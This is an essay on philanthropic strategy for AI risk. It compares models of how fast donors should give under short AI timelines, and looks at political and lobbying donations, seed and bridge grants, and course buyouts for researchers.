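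The logarithm also makes the answer depend on whether the donor counts in dollars or in millions of dollars. Suppose a donor with $10 billion could spend half of it to raise the chance of survival from 80%. Counting in dollars, this is worthwhile if the chance rises above about 82.5%, but counting in millions, it has to rise above 86.5%. The choice of unit is arbitrary, so the model's exact rates don't deserve much trust. Dickens calls it a toy model and relies only on the general finding that donors should spend faster if timelines are shorter.

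The 5% is also a rate for the whole field. If the field is spending 2% a year, a small donor who agrees with the model should give everything now, since her money won't bring the total anywhere near 5%. In 2021, Dickens thought it more likely than not that funders were spending too slowly.

### What happens if leftover money is worthless?

Dickens returned to the question in May 2026 with a simpler method in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*. He had put much of his money from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund and now earns very little, so the fund may be most of what he ever gives. This time he assumes that his money stops mattering after the singularity, the point when AI transforms everything.

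Early gifts have longer to pay off and late ones benefit from better information, so if he knew the date he would give the same amount every year until then. He doesn't know it, so he splits the money between the possible dates. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, he puts half the fund on each. The first half pays out 20% a year and the second 10%. Overall, he gives 15% of the fund each year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. In general,

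share given in year n = P(n)/n + P(n + 1)/(n + 1) + P(n + 2)/(n + 2) + …

where P(n) is the chance that the singularity comes in year n. With a median of seven years, he should give about 20% of the fund in the first year and less each year after that.

The same method gives higher figures with a constant h, because that allows for the singularity coming next year. At h = 10%, the donor gives 26% in the first year and 52% within three years. At h = 25%, the figures are 46% and 79%. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since another year without a singularity is evidence about when it will come.

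The method leaves out investment returns. Dickens assumes 5% a year after inflation, which hardly changes the answer. A commenter thought 50–100% a year was more reasonable for funds that bet on AI, given such funds' past returns. The commenter also reasoned that AI, robotics and chips are about 3% of the world's capital today and would be most of it after an intelligence explosion, so an investment in them could grow about thirtyfold over a decade.

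Thirtyfold growth over ten years is about 40% a year, less than the commenter's own range but still enough to justify waiting at h = 25%. Dickens replied that a fund's excellent record is weak evidence about its future, because outperforming funds tend to fall back to average and shares that have risen sharply for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. He wanted a reason to think the market still underprices AI.

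### MacAskill's case for waiting

Will MacAskill argued in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, July 2026) that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. He thinks most philanthropic money should be donated during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, or about 1.5% a year, which is much slower than even Dickens's first model.

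MacAskill's main reason for saving, apart from the returns, is that donors will be able to buy AI labour. Today a funder may wait a year or more while an organisation finds and trains staff. If AI systems can fully replace human researchers, the funder can rent as many systems as she can afford and put them to work the same day. Dickens's first model assumed that donors could turn money into research instantly at any scale. He admitted this was unrealistic, but MacAskill predicts it will become roughly true.

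He would direct these AI researchers towards subjects that companies would otherwise neglect, including defences against engineered pandemics, information security, interpretability, and even population ethics. He also expects "crazy philanthropic bargains" when thinking becomes cheap and other prices haven't yet adjusted. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions could take advantage of these bargains.

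However, the returns and the deadline are linked. A hundredfold gain from its listing would value Anthropic at $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. That could hardly happen unless AI had already transformed the economy. So donors would mostly receive the biggest gains at about the time when many people think it will be too late to help.

Suppose AI shares rise tenfold if transformative AI arrives and stay flat if it doesn't. A donor who keeps $1 million in these shares will have $10 million if it arrives, or $1 million if it doesn't and donations are still as useful as they are now. Saving is better only if a dollar given after transformative AI arrives does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar given now. If the shares rise a hundredfold, the threshold is a hundredth. Surprisingly, theTAI arrival probability doesn't affect this threshold, even though much of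 the argument about saving is about timelines.

MacAskill's view easily meets that standard because he denies that AGI is a deadline at all, but Mowshowitz's view doesn't. A comment on the dispute quotes Mowshowitz calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" because, by the time the money has grown, either people will have lost control or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful.

They also value different things. MacAskill thinks steering towards the best possible futures may matter more than preventing extinction, and some of that steering could plausibly happen late. For a donor who mainly wants to prevent a takeover, money spent late is worth much less.

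#### What could go wrong with buying AI labour?

MacAskill's biggest worry is that giving money away well may require learning from experience one step at a time, which AI thinking can't speed up. For example, a funder who wants to know whether a new policy group can persuade a regulator has to wait to see how the regulator responds. He also considers whether new money will crowd out the donor, whether fast spending will attract grifters, and whether a richer world will offer worse opportunities.

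Donors who save may also be outbid by AI companies, which will want the same AI researchers to build the next model and could have much more money than any philanthropist. A dollar may buy more research than it does today but still only a tiny share of the total. Some research also can't wait. Forethought's own *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses how challenges that arise early and opportunities that disappear early limit what people can leave to an aligned superintelligence.

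The argument for saving is strongest for a period of months or years in which AI systems can do good research and humans still decide what happens. Jackson Wagner describes such a period in a discussion of ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025). Donors would have more money than they do now and a clearer idea of what matters, but so would everyone else. Saving some money for that period makes sense if it lasts two years, but if it lasts only two months, bank delays could cause a donor to miss it.

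MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that they have no trouble spending their money quickly, so they don't need to wait for AI labour to help them spend it. They also can't easily invest in hedge funds that specialise in AI.

### Manifund's reply

Manifund is a nonprofit that gives individual regrantors budgets to hand out. In August, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* said large donors should give 30–50% before the end of 2029.

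| Proposal | Share given by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft | 5% |
| Dickens's 2021 model, AGI 10 years away | About 15% |
| Manifund | 30–50% |
| Dickens's 2026 method, h = 10% | 52% |
| Dickens's 2026 method, h = 25% | 79% |

One of the three main arguments in Carol N's (2026) reply is that other donors are already invested in AI, so their money will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year and supplies half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until her $1 billion becomes $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that new donors are waiting to give will have become $1 trillion a year. She will then supply 1% of the total, so giving now is 50 times better when measured by her share.

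The tenfold growth doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies her money and everyone else's equally. She ends up with 1% at any return, from nothing to a hundredfold. The result depends on total giving rising from $2 billion to $100 billion a year before any growth.

That jump is too large for AI risk work. AI risk funding could plausibly total $2 billion this year, but the $100 billion is the top of Ransohoff's estimate for what Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation might give to all causes. If 3% of that went to AI risk work, other donors would give $3 billion a year. The $1 billion would then be a quarter of the total, and giving now would be twice as good by Manifund's measure.

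#### Is a share of the total the right measure?

This measure works well for contests. An extra $1 million can change the result of a campaign in which each side has $2 million, but it makes little difference if each side has $200 million. But research donors aren't competing with each other. A way to detect deception in AI models works just as well when other donors have funded a thousand other projects. A gift to research loses value only because other donors may have already funded the best projects, and how much it loses depends on how much worse the remaining ones are.

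Measuring a small gift by its share of total funding amounts to assuming that the good done grows with the logarithm of that total, so each doubling adds the same amount of good. Under this assumption, the value of an extra dollar falls steeply as funding grows. It falls more gently if the good done grows with the square root of total funding. The table compares $1 billion given now with $10 billion given later, using Manifund's totals.

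| Good done grows with | If a dollar buys the same later | If a dollar buys 100 times as much later |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | Later is 10 times better | Later is 1,000 times better |
| Its square root | Now is 2.6 times better | Later is 3.8 times better |
| Its logarithm | Now is 69 times better | Now is 69 times better |

Cheap AI labour reverses the answer in the middle row but makes no difference in the bottom row, because there it helps every donor equally. MacAskill and Manifund could therefore agree about timelines, returns and the price of AI labour, and still reach opposite answers about whether to give now or save, if they disagree about how many good projects will be left.

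With the smaller jump to $3 billion, and if a dollar buys as much later as it does now, using the square root makes waiting twice as good. But a three-year wait at h = 25% would more than cancel that. The case for giving now is probably only fairly good, though the share measure makes it look overwhelming.

#### Gifts that make later gifts better

Manifund also argues that money given now creates better ways to give in one to five years. New organisations need time to work out what to do, earn trust and find staff. Funders need practice, and the more they give now, the sooner they can see what worked. Carol N doubts that donors can quickly go from giving small sums to huge ones and still give well.

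MacAskill agrees with much of this. He divides philanthropy into ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now so that the donor can give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund replies that ordinary giving and this kind of preparation are much the same, since nearly any grant to a young organisation also helps it grow.

Some grants made now prepare for later money. A grant that turns a five-person group into one that can manage fifty people, or direct a thousand AI researchers, does this, while a grant for a single report mostly doesn't. Dickens made a similar distinction in reply to a comment on his first model, where he noted that labour can't be saved but people can use it to recruit others. In one rough run, with recruitment returning 20% a year and AGI expected around 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit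 until 2050. If AGI is a few years away, there is much less time to recruit.

The third argument is about who will be in charge. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually hand the running of her foundation to an aligned AI. Carol N replies that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. That objection is fair for money meant to solve alignment, because the donor would need to know the AI was aligned before trusting it with the problem. The objection is weaker against paying AI systems to do research that people still check.

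MacAskill also wants donors to keep giving now. He thinks there are good opportunities for perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks there is room for more and mentions elections and its own regranting programme, so it would benefit if donors agreed.

For a large donor, spending 30–50% by the end of 2029 seems more reasonable than MacAskill's 5%. His figure makes sense only if AI shares rise sharply, AI labour is available to outsiders, and good projects remain unfunded, all while people still have enough control for the money to matter. But the largest donors may end up near his figure without intending to. If Coefficient can't find enough grantmakers, it will have to hold some of its money regardless of what any model implies, and the most useful early spending may be on fixing that shortage.

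### Giving before the new donors arrive

Jeff Kaufman made a version of Manifund's argument for ordinary donors in December 2025, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year, once Anthropic's employees could sell shares. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

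When a commenter asked how fast the value of extra money falls, Kaufman replied that his point was more about smooth funding. A charity that grows from $1.2 million to $10 million has a slightly easier year than one that grows from $1.1 million to $10.1 million. He knows from running a biosecurity project that programmes take time to expand. He also regrets not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

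Kaufman's argument works only if the new donors will fund the same charity as the current donor. Someone who supports a group that wants to halt AI development should expect much less of the new money to go there, so the prospect of that money gives her less reason to hurry. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might mainly want to fund different things than he does, and that the company could fail or take a long time to go public.

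The company listed in under a year. Most employees can't sell their shares until spring 2027, so a gift in December 2026 would still arrive several months before theirs, but this reason for giving early won't last much longer. If the employees' donations turn out to be small or slow to arrive, a donor who gave early has lost little, because her charity had a larger budget in 2026 and a smaller one in 2027.

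### Will the donor still want to give?

People who plan to give later may abandon the plan as their values gradually change, which effective altruists call value drift. A donor who saves for ten years may get used to being rich, have children, or stop caring about AI.

The risk that a donor stops wanting to give raises the return she needs from waiting, just as h does. If that risk is 5% a year, the return she needs rises from 11% to 17% when h is 10%, and from 33% to 40% when h is 25%. The 5% is only an example, and the risk probably varies a lot between donors.

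A donor-advised fund removes part of the risk, since its money must eventually go to charity. *Giving later*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favoured giving to such a fund now and letting it invest the money, partly because visible giving encourages others to give. But the donor can still lose interest in AI risk and recommend grants to other causes, or put off recommending any.

MacAskill suggests a stricter commitment, in which the donor irrevocably gives her money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits what it can fund. He and Mia Taylor returned to the idea in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), which discusses why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving.

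Apart from returns, the main benefit of waiting is learning more. But a constitution strict enough to stop a donor who has lost interest from leaving AI risk might also stop a well-informed donor from leaving a kind of research that had failed. Handing the choice to a person with similar values keeps more flexibility, though that person's values can drift too. Giving the money now avoids having to balance flexibility against the risk of drift.

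### How far should one person run down savings?

Kaufman and his wife, Julia, had given half their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave $142,488, or 81% of their income, according to his *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026). About half came from their ordinary savings, which they drew down by $72,000 while putting about $51,000 into retirement accounts. He now thinks they should stop the retirement contributions too.

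He expects one of three futures. If AI goes very badly, long-term savings will be mostly useless and the couple will wish they had done more. If it goes very well, everyone will be rich and the couple won't need the money. Their savings would give them a better life only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he thinks is becoming unlikely.

He leaves out of the main list a future in which most people survive but lose their jobs and get little help. In a footnote he says that a bad future short of extinction is probably the largest risk, but he doubts that saving somewhat more would make much difference in it. Caleb Maresca, another participant in the 2025 discussion, takes this future more seriously. He argues that if AI displaces nearly all labour, people's wealth will depend mostly on what they already owned. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* also makes an exception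 for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, though its author suspects that being able to change direction quickly is worth more than savings.

Kaufman would be financially secure even if he turned out to be wrong. If the couple used savings to pay off their house, they would have about $1 million left, and with rent from tenants they could expect around $100,000 a year without working. Their net worth rose 18% after inflation while they were drawing down savings, because their retirement investments did well. A 28-year-old with $40,000 in the bank doesn't have that security and so shouldn't copy the 81%.

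Even he puts only a 55% chance on AI or something else changing the world substantially by 2028. By then, he expects to have given away all the couple's savings outside retirement accounts. If 2028 is fairly normal, the other 45%, they could still donate from their salaries, but they couldn't make a large gift if an unusually good opportunity came up. Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives only about a 20% chance of AIs better than any human expert before 2029, which would make savings even more likely to be useful later.

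Giving early can be expensive for a young donor if transformative AI doesn't arrive. At 5% a year, $100,000 given away at 35 would have grown to about $430,000 by 65. A donor can reduce this risk by first setting aside enough to live on in case transformative AI doesn't arrive, or does and leaves her out of work, and applying a spending rule only to the rest.

Suppose the software engineer has $300,000 saved and decides to keep $120,000, enough for two years of expenses, regardless of any forecast. Under Dickens's 2026 method, she would give about $46,000 of the remaining $180,000 this year if h = 10%, or $83,000 if h = 25%. A year later, she would update h and apply the method to what was left.

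Dan Pandori limits his plan by date instead. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pledged to donate any additional money he would otherwise save. The pledge lasts until 2030 unless he renews it, and ends early if he takes a job at a nonprofit. He may still save enough to keep up with inflation and fill his workplace retirement account, where his employer adds 50 cents to each dollar. That match makes up for a delay of nearly four years at h = 10% but less than a year and a half at h = 25%, so on a short timeline the account is mostly for his own security. This kind of rule seems sensible for someone with a good income, because he can stop in 2030 and still have everything he had saved before the pledge.

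#### Is it ever right to borrow?

Borrowing to donate brings future gifts forward. If the engineer borrows $10,000 at 12% interest and repays it in one payment after three years, she pays about $14,000 that she could otherwise have donated then. At h = 25%, that later gift would be worth only about $5,900 today, so borrowing looks better. At h = 10%, it would be worth about $10,200, so she should wait. Whether to borrow at 12% therefore depends on h, which nobody knows accurately enough to settle the choice.

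The calculation also assumes that she can repay the loan. AI might take her job before the loan is due, and she would then owe $14,000 just when her savings had to last longest. She would still owe the money if her timeline turned out to be wrong. She shouldn't borrow in the expectation that the world will end before she has to repay, because she would be risking the lender's money on a forecast the lender hasn't agreed to.

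A donor who already has cheap debt, such as a fixed-rate mortgage at 5%, and a secure income can make the normal payments and donate what she would have used to pay it off early. Donating is better than paying down the loan as long as she keeps her reserve, because 5% is below the 11% break-even at h = 10%. Kaufman, who also has a fixed-rate mortgage, says he doesn't want to lock up money in the house.

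Manifold Markets proposed a swap for people whose wealth is in shares they can't sell. It would have let Anthropic employees fund charities at once with a cash donor's money, without anyone taking on debt. As of April 2025, Anthropic wasn't very interested and was working on a different arrangement using donor-advised funds. Now that most employees can expect to sell within about six months, giving immediately would save about 5% of the money's value at h = 10% and 13% at h = 25%. An employee who wants to help a group that will run out of money in February still has good reason to look for a cash donor, but taking out a personal loan to give before the lockup ends would rarely be worth the risk.

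## What can small donors fund that large funders cannot?

An engineer with $7,000 to spare can donate to a candidate for Congress, which Good Ventures can't do, though it has given away more than $5 billion according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Small donors can also support groups that large funders find too controversial, or that are too small and new for large funders to notice.

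### What holds large funders back?

Good Ventures is a private foundation, and US law bars foundations from contributing to political campaigns. Foundations can fund a 501(c)(4) only for non-partisan work, and the procedure is more onerous than for an ordinary charity, so most prefer not to. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from before Anthropic's listing, most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes also rule out significant gifts to 501(c)(4)s.

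Other limits are about reputation. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. A conservative group benefits from having conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. A French donor who gives €5,000 to a French think tank therefore provides European backing, which Good Ventures can't provide with a grant of any size.

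*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025) lists the areas that Good Ventures had left or was funding only partly. Some of the list is now out of date.

| Area | January 2025, according to Todd | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Good Ventures had stopped funding many | Since October 2025 it has considered more of them, case by case |
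| Digital sentience | Stopped | Open to it again since October 2025 |
| Rationalist groups, such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Stopped | The October update didn't mention them |
| High-school outreach | Stopped | The October update didn't mention it |
| Technical safety nonprofits | Probably underfunded | Coefficient's technical grants more than tripled in 2025 |
| Political campaigns | Not allowed | Still not allowed |

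The return to conservative groups is only partial. A day after the October update, Coefficient still cited them as its example of good projects that might not suit Good Ventures.

Todd guessed that groups in the neglected areas could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he estimated that these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded. The fund gave out over $19 million, exceeding its target of $5 million to $15 million, but still left gaps.

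His suggestions for filling those gaps are more out of date. For example, he thought the training programme MATS could use more money, but Coefficient has since given it nearly $40 million.

### Is an outside donor's dollar worth two to five times as much?

Coefficient says it can typically point outside donors to grants it believes are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar on AI safety. It hasn't published a calculation, but it gives four reasons: some excellent projects fall outside Good Ventures' interests, policy groups need varied funders, independent donors can correct Coefficient's mistakes, and the whole field is short of money. The last reason doesn't support the ratio, because it applies equally to Good Ventures' own dollars.

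Coefficient also has a stake in the answer. In the article, it invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors that year, to over $200 million. But it is admitting that its biggest client's money does less good at the margin, and Todd's range overlaps with Coefficient's. A factor of about two seems believable for a well-chosen gift.

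The estimate is for grants that Coefficient's staff pick for large donors, so an outside donor with $5,000 may not do as well. It is also over a year old, and Coefficient has increased its spending a lot since. If Good Ventures now funds weaker projects at the margin, the ratio has gone up, but if it has filled the best funding gaps, the ratio has gone down.

Matching is the easiest of Coefficient's reasons to quantify. Many of its best grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget. If a group won't take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures, so a $10,000 gift brings in $20,000 in total. The value of the extra $10,000 depends on what Good Ventures would otherwise have done with it. If the money would have gone unspent because there were too few grantmakers, it is worth nearly as much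 as the gift itself.

A donor can justify a fair amount of delay if it lets her find a recipient that is twice as good. Searching for three months reduces her gift's value by 7% if the yearly chance that it becomes too late to help is 25%, and by 3% if that chance is 10%.

### Should donors switch from research to lobbying?

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that individuals should donate to 501(c)(4)s instead of research charities. A safety technique reduces risk only if companies use it. The law has to require this because a company in a race may skip anything that slows it down. In 2025, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000. Individuals have to close that gap because most institutions can't or won't.

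The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because it measures a whole industry against one group. It also predates most of this year's political money, including Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action. Still, one commenter with five or six years of lobbying experience had seen only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety in the past 6–12 months, which suggests that lobbying, at least in Britain, may be shorter of money than of people.

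#### What does the lost tax deduction cost?

The post gives the example of a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a research charity. Under a rule that took effect in 2026, she can't deduct the first $25,000 of her giving, which is 0.5% of her income. Deducting the other $975,000 at 35% saves her $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. A gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) that lobbies would cost her the same, because she couldn't deduct it. For the two gifts to do equal good, lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as research, ignoring state taxes.

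For most people, lobbying needs a smaller advantage to make up for the lost tax deduction. Suppose the software engineer who donates $100,000 a year earns $250,000, and each dollar she deducts saves her 24 cents in tax. Lobbying then has to be only 1.3 times as good as a deductible donation. For someone who gives $1,000 and takes the standard deduction, the tax difference is tiny.

#### Is a 501(c)(4) the right target?

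One commenter replied that the important distinction is between research and advocacy, not between two parts of the tax code, and the post's author agreed that this distinction matters more. Palisade, PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all do advocacy as 501(c)(3)s, so a donor can support a good deal of advocacy and still deduct her donations. The commenter thought nearly all such groups were short of money because large funders dislike campaigns about extinction.

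Lobbying is also hard for outsiders to judge, because a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation with a Senate aide, whereas researchers publish papers that others can check. A commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* agreed that individuals should generally favour these groups but couldn't tell which were effective or most in need. Some advocacy may also do harm. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* said PauseAI US was likely to be net-negative, though this commenter also hoped to raise money for their own project.

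Research and law are also less separate than the argument implies. A law that requires companies to test models for deception achieves little if nobody knows how to test for it. Donors should probably move some money towards advocacy because large funders neglect it, but the case for moving all their money is weak.

Small donors can help show that an organization has broad support. The Secure AI Project wants individual donations of any size for this reason. ControlAI, however, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

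### What did political giving buy in 2026?

An individual can give a candidate for Congress $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz face the same limit. Campaigns value this "hard money" because they decide how to spend it, whereas super PACs can raise unlimited sums but can't coordinate with the candidates they support. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 direct donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

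Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises political donors, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. *Stop donating to AI safety research* repeats this estimate without checking it.

The most expensive test was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores and an industry super PAC spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg and then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. The safety side got a vote for its policies, but it might have got that vote without spending anything.

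November looked much better for safety groups, but the split by party suggests that money did not decide the races. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million of spending by safety groups and their populist allies, against $27.9 million by the industry side. The four Democrats she names as backed by the Public First network, which Anthropic helped to fund, all won, but four of the five Republicans it backed lost.

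Two populist groups did even better, since every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, and Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to his party's gains, but it is only one race.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and spent $74.7 million on losing sides. Since that much money failed to elect the industry's candidates, the smaller sums spent by the safety side probably weren't what elected its own.

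Political money can also work by changing what politicians fear. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. But he expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after these results, and suspects that a strong AI bill will pass in the first few months of 2027. That would be a large return on $44.4 million if the spending did much to bring it about, but Democrats had already made AI a priority, and they won by enough to need few Republican votes.

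In *Donations*, Jeff Kaufman reports that he and his wife gave $14,000 each to the campaigns of Bores and Scott Wiener, and $7,000 to Manny Rutinel's in Colorado. Wiener and Rutinel won. The couple usually prefer to give through funds, whose staff have more time to investigate, but campaign finance rules don't allow that for political donations.

#### Whose money is it?

Individual donors matter more to these campaigns than one would expect from Anthropic's $40 million, because the company barred the use of its first $20 million to influence federal elections (Transformer, *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). But many of these donors work in the AI industry. Public First's super PAC raised $3.4 million between April and June, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive and more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to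 Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

This gives opponents an easy attack. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the AI donors buying political influence, alongside the investors who fund the other side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. Voters who distrust AI companies may not care which one a candidate's money came from. A donation from someone with no connection to the industry is therefore worth more to a campaign than its size suggests.

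#### Is it too late to give to campaigns?

The next regular elections to Congress are in November 2028. A gift that takes effect then keeps 82% of its value at h = 10% and 58% at h = 25%, and new members take office two months after that. But lobbying can affect the Congress that meets in January 2027, so even if Stein-Perlman was right about campaigns in spring 2026, a donor with a short timeline should probably favour advocacy groups this winter.

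### Which way of giving suits a small donor?

The *Donation guide* (2025) sorts the options by how much time a donor has. For someone with less than an hour, it recommends a fund, whose managers choose between applications, or a donor lottery. A donor with more time can look for projects herself or use Manifund, where she can back a project directly or nominate a regrantor to choose for her.

| Way to give | Speed | Donor's effort | Risk of backing a project that informed funders rejected |
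|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a project | Immediate, once she has chosen | Hours to weeks | High, unless she asks who else has considered it |
| Fund | Depends on its grant rounds | Minutes | Low, if the managers talk to other funders |
| Regranting | Often fast, because one person decides | An hour or two to choose a regrantor | Moderate, since one enthusiast can approve a grant |
| Donor lottery | Slow, because the money waits for the draw | Minutes to enter, weeks for the winner | Low if the winner investigates properly |

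Funds aren't always quick. *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety projects among others, began holding grant rounds in early 2025. An applicant who just misses a deadline may have to wait for the next round.

In a donor lottery, people pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of directing the whole pot, so on average she directs $5,000. But if the winner spends 40 hours on research, her expected share of the work is only two hours. Spending 40 hours makes sense for $100,000 but rarely for $5,000. The drawback is that waiting six months for the draw reduces the money's value by 5% at h = 10% and by 13% at h = 25%.

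#### What does a rejection mean?

A small donor who looks for neglected projects will find many that other funders have turned down. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024* was raising money for a project that had received only a small early grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The commenter said this should lower people's opinion of the work but raise their estimate of what an extra donation would do.

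Which effect is larger depends on why the funder said no. Suppose 30% of projects are good, and a careful funder approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest. Suppose a gift to an approved project only gets it money a year sooner than the funder would, while a gift to any other project adds its full amount to that project's funding.

| What the large funder did | Chance the project is good | Value per $100 given, h = 10% | Value per $100 given, h = 25% |
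|---|---|---|---|
| Approved it | 63% | $6 | $16 |
| Rejected it on the merits | 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Couldn't consider it, for legal or political reasons | 30% | $30 | $30 |

The best gifts in this example go to projects that the large funder never judged. A project that the funder rejected on its merits is unlikely to be a good use of a small donor's money, unless the donor knows something the funder didn't.

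Outsiders often can't tell which kind of rejection a group received. According to a comment on *lukeprog's quick takes*, Good Ventures used to approve nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so if Open Philanthropy didn't recommend a grant, it was usually because the staff thought other grants were better. Now the reason may only be that Good Ventures doesn't fund that kind of work. The donor should ask the group what reason it was given and, if possible, ask the funder too.

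### Why favour seed and bridge grants when time is short?

Todd suggests that small donors act as "angel donors", who find promising new groups and pass them on to Coefficient once those groups have something to show. Coefficient can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, individual researchers, and anyone who needs an answer quickly. Manifund similarly compares its regrantors to angel investors in a comment on *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Another commenter said Todd's post had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly.

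A seed grant pays for a project's first few months. Suppose $20,000 lets two people start now and win a $1 million grant six months earlier than they otherwise would. Moving $1 million of work forward by six months is worth $134,000 at h = 25% and $51,000 at h = 10%. But most new projects never win such a grant. If one in five does, the average gain falls to about $27,000 or $10,000, so the speedup alone justifies the seed grant only at the higher h. At h = 10%, the donor also has to expect something useful from the first six months, or think that the project would never have started without her.

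A bridge grant keeps an existing project going until its next grant arrives. If a researcher costs $10,000 a month and her group's renewal is three months late, $30,000 keeps her in her job. Without the grant, she may take another job. If the group then needs a year to replace her, it loses a year of work, four times what the grant would have paid for, and may not have time to make it up before transformative AI arrives.

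The donor should first find out whether the group's grant renewal is late or in doubt. If the main funder has already decided to drop the group, bridge funding usually just delays its closure by three months. If the funder has approved the money and the paperwork is slow, an interest-free loan would also cover the gap, and the donor could give the $30,000 to someone else once it is repaid.

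## How can researchers be freed from other duties, and does it help?

Another way to get more AI risk work done soon is to free the people already doing it from other duties. Professors have many such duties. In a survey of 4,357 professors at about 150 US research universities, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*) found that professors expected to work roughly 50 hours a week. According to *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), professors expect to spend about 20 hours a week on research, 7 on raising money, and 24 on teaching, administration and everything else.

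If a donor could move five of those other hours to research, the professor would do a quarter more research, and nobody would have to find or train a new researcher. It is hard to make sure that the professor gets those hours soon and spends them on research.

### How does a teaching buyout work?

In a course buyout, a donor pays the university to release a professor from teaching one course. The professor doesn't earn more, because the donor's money replaces part of the salary the university would have paid. Under the University of Iowa's *Course Buyout Policy*, the college can use some of the savings to hire an adjunct (a part-time teacher) or a visiting academic for the course, and it keeps the rest.

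To release a professor from teaching a course, universities usually charge a percentage of the professor's salary, plus a share of benefits such as health insurance. The rate per course is at least 10% at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (*Guidelines on Teaching and Research Grant Buy Out*), 12.5% at Wayne State University (*Course Buyout and Course Release Policy*), 15% at Syracuse University (*Faculty Course Buy Out Policy*), and 20% for natural scientists at the University of Oregon (*Policy on Course Buyouts*). The University of North Carolina's journalism school charges 15%, up to $15,000 (UNC Hussman's *Course Buyouts, Releases and Banking*). An engineering department at Virginia Tech charges a flat $15,000.

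| University | Price of one course on a $90,000 salary, before benefits | On a $150,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| UMSL (minimum) | $9,000 | $15,000 |
| Wayne State University | $11,250 | $18,750 |
| UNC Hussman | $13,500 | $15,000 |
| Syracuse University | $13,500 | $22,500 |
| Virginia Tech (one department) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| University of Oregon (natural sciences) | $18,000 | $30,000 |

At most of these universities, freeing a well-paid computer scientist from other duties costs far more than freeing a philosopher, even if their replacements would cost the same.

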